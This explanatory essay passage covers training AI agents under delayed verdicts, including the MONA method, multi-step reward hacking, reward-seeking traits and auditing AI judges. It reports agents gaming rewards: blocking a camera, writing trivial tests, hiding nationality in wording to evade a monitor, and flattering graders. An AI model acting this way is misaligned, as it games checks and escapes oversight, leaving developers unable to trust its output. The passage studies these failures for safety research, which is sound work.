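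### Approval in advance

If overseers can spot a bad decision on the first day, a developer could reward each step as the agent takes it and ignore the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this type. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

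r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the next steps, and γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score:

r₀ + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

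The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps combine to earn a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. In one of the researchers' three tests, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. It receives 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box enter the hole, but an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can then score with both boxes. If the honest route takes five steps and the dishonest one takes 15, the totals are

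honest: 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96

camera blocked: 2 − 13 × 0.01 = 1.87

Ordinary training passes the later reward back to the step that blocked the camera. Under MONA, that step earns −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, and the overseer has no reason to approve. In the original experiments with a neural network, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

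The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now long out of date. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded based on how many of those tests the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

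In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still used nationality, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference.

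In all three tests, the two training methods used the same rewards, so MONA didn't depend on anyone noticing the cheating. But the researchers designed the tasks to make multi-step cheating easy to study, and two of them had only two steps. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but we can learn little from them about how often it would matter in a year-long project.

In a further experiment directly relevant to late verdicts, the researchers made approval in the loan task depend on results. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval reflected whether that decision was right. The model soon learned to hide nationality in its wording again, because this helped the frozen copy decide correctly. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the plan achieves. They therefore disagree with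 Liang and colleagues, who showed raters simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but expect it to encourage cheating that takes several.

### What the method gives up

MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer to approve its next action, though it no longer gains from making later approvals easier to get.

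The larger drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor in other ways.

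They compromise by counting real rewards from the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In the camera task, counting more steps helped when the approval was inaccurate, but counting too many brought the cheating back.

*No Reset* (2026) suggests what a developer loses by ignoring later results. It compares agents trained on sequences of tasks using only each task's own reward with agents that also received some credit for how later tasks in the sequence went. The agents without that extra credit stopped improving earlier and scored lower in all three evaluations on new sequences. Those evaluations measured performance, so they don't show whether the extra credit also led to more cheating.

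Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the camera task's perfect approval with something closer to a real overseer's. He trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Since it had barely learned to push boxes, it was unlikely to have learned to cheat by blocking the camera, so the result leaves open whether imperfect approval is safe.

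One participant in a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* expects training on results to stay limited to short periods for practical reasons. The participant still wants to use MONA, because a system could develop long-term desires by accident even if its training rewards only short-term results.

### The same four choices, judged twice

Suppose the foundation's agent can start a project in one of four ways. The table shows how an overseer would rate each in 2026, how the panel would rate it in 2036, and what it would really be worth.

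| Choice | Approval in 2026 | Verdict in 2036 | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound project | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The same project, with part of the budget spent on articles promoting its field | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| A fashionable project that will fail | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| An odd-looking project that will succeed | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Training on the overseer's approval favours the fashionable project, which is the worst of the four, while training on the panel's verdict favours the odd-looking one, which is the best. But few years will offer a project like that, and without it, training on the verdict favours the promotional articles, which make the panel more generous and the project less useful. The overseer doesn't have to suspect a plan to influence anyone to mark the articles down, because they cost money and don't seem to help.

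The foundation can improve the approvals by spending more on them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a research project or open a prediction market before giving a score, as long as nobody uses the actual result. The foundation could therefore use the forecasting methods here too, by asking forecasters in 2026 what the panel will think in 2036 and rewarding the agent immediately.

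The wording of the forecasting question then matters. If forecasters have to predict the panel's rating, they will foresee the effect of the promotional articles and give that choice an 8, so the agent will learn to commission articles after all. They would have no reason to count the articles' effect on the panel if they had to predict how many patients will benefit. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem in the loan task, where traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward and so raise the approval.

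Overseers will also want to learn from their mistakes when the verdicts arrive. If they notice in 2036 that projects with promotional articles did well, they may start to approve of such articles, and the results will then influence training through the overseers' approval. They could reduce this risk by learning mainly from projects that the agent neither chose nor ran, and from patient data instead of ratings.

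### Why seeking reward can spread

So far, the foundation's agent has chosen the articles because training happened to favour them. It could also work out what its judges want and act accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking* from *reward-seeking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the developers didn't intend, which a system can do without any concept of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and then doing it. A reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects the grader to catch it otherwise. Late verdicts on its work would then look excellent until it found a judge it could fool.

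Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more and more with its supposed grader as training went on. Several researchers have since tried to explain why a trait like this would spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if attempts multiply in proportion to their reward, the change in how common a trait is equals

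(covariance of the trait with reward) / (average reward)

Suppose the agent thinks about what the panel wants in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts earn 6 on average and the others earn 5, so the overall average is 5.2. The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.16, and the trait's share rises by 0.16 / 5.2, or about three percentage points, in one round. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded only the quality of an action, and a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. A trait that doesn't appear in any attempt can't spread, even if it would be useful.

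Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general way to measure these pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a trick specific to vaccine projects adds 1 point to the reward, while working out what the judges want adds 0.5 points to any project. An agent that runs only vaccine projects gains more from the trick. If vaccines are one of ten equally common kinds of project, the trick adds only 0.1 points on average, while working out what the judges want still adds 0.5.

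*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. This is a concern for anyone who wants one agent to handle many kinds of long project, because variety also makes the agent's skills general.

It is still unclear how common the effect is in practice. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce Højmark and colleagues' result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the increase in o3 may depend on features of its training that Olmo 3 didn't share.

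### Uses that survive the delay

A verdict that comes too late to improve one agent can still help train its successor. Records of the agent's work are more useful if they include each step and the reasons for it, because people can then look for the decision that went wrong, as Kirgis and colleagues did. This training carries the usual risk of leakage, and verdicts that the old agent influenced will mislead the new one.

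Late verdicts may be most valuable as a check on faster evaluators. Suppose an AI judge rates 1,000 recommendations as they are made and gives them an average of 6.4. The panel later reviews 100 of them, chosen at random, and gives an average of 5.7, where the AI judge had given the same 100 an average of 6.5. The AI judge seems to be too generous by 0.8 points, so the best estimate for all 1,000 is

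6.4 + (5.7 − 6.5) = 5.6

How much this helps depends on how well the AI judge's ratings agree with the panel's. If each set has a standard deviation of 2 points and their correlation is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.13. The panel alone would need to review about 250 cases to match that. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard error is 0.25, worse than the 0.20 the foundation would get by ignoring the AI judge. In Thelwall and colleagues' study of grant applications, even the best language model had a correlation of no more than 0.2 with individual reviewers, so the foundation shouldn't assume the combination will help.

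The sample also has to include both good and bad work. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't assess their AI reviewer because both papers in their sample were bad. A foundation that funds only projects its AI judge rates highly will have the opposite problem, unless it also funds a few at random.

Repeatedly checking the AI judge's ratings against later verdicts can show whether training has begun to exploit the judge. Suppose it gives the agents of 2026, 2028 and 2030 average ratings of 6.0, 6.6 and 7.2, while the later verdicts on their work are 5.5, 5.6 and 5.4. The agents have become better at getting high ratings from the AI judge without getting better at their work. With a ten-year panel, the foundation would discover this in 2040. Results that arrive after a year or two would give a rougher warning much sooner.

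An audit needs far fewer verdicts than training does. A developer can spend thousands of times more on deciding whether to keep using an agent than on each reward in training, and can wait for the evidence. One well-documented case of an agent hiding a failed trial might be enough to withdraw the agent. Because no reward depends on the audit, the agent has had little chance to learn how to pass it. Replacing agents that fail still selects for agents that pass, but one decision a year is very weak selection compared with the millions of updates in training.

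The remaining use of a late verdict is as the condition for a promised reward, as with the billion-dollar button. The foundation could tell its agent in 2026 that a good verdict in 2036 will bring it something it values. This would work only if the agent has such values, believes the foundation and can't get the reward in an easier way. The foundation would also have to keep a copy of the agent for ten years to be able to reward it.
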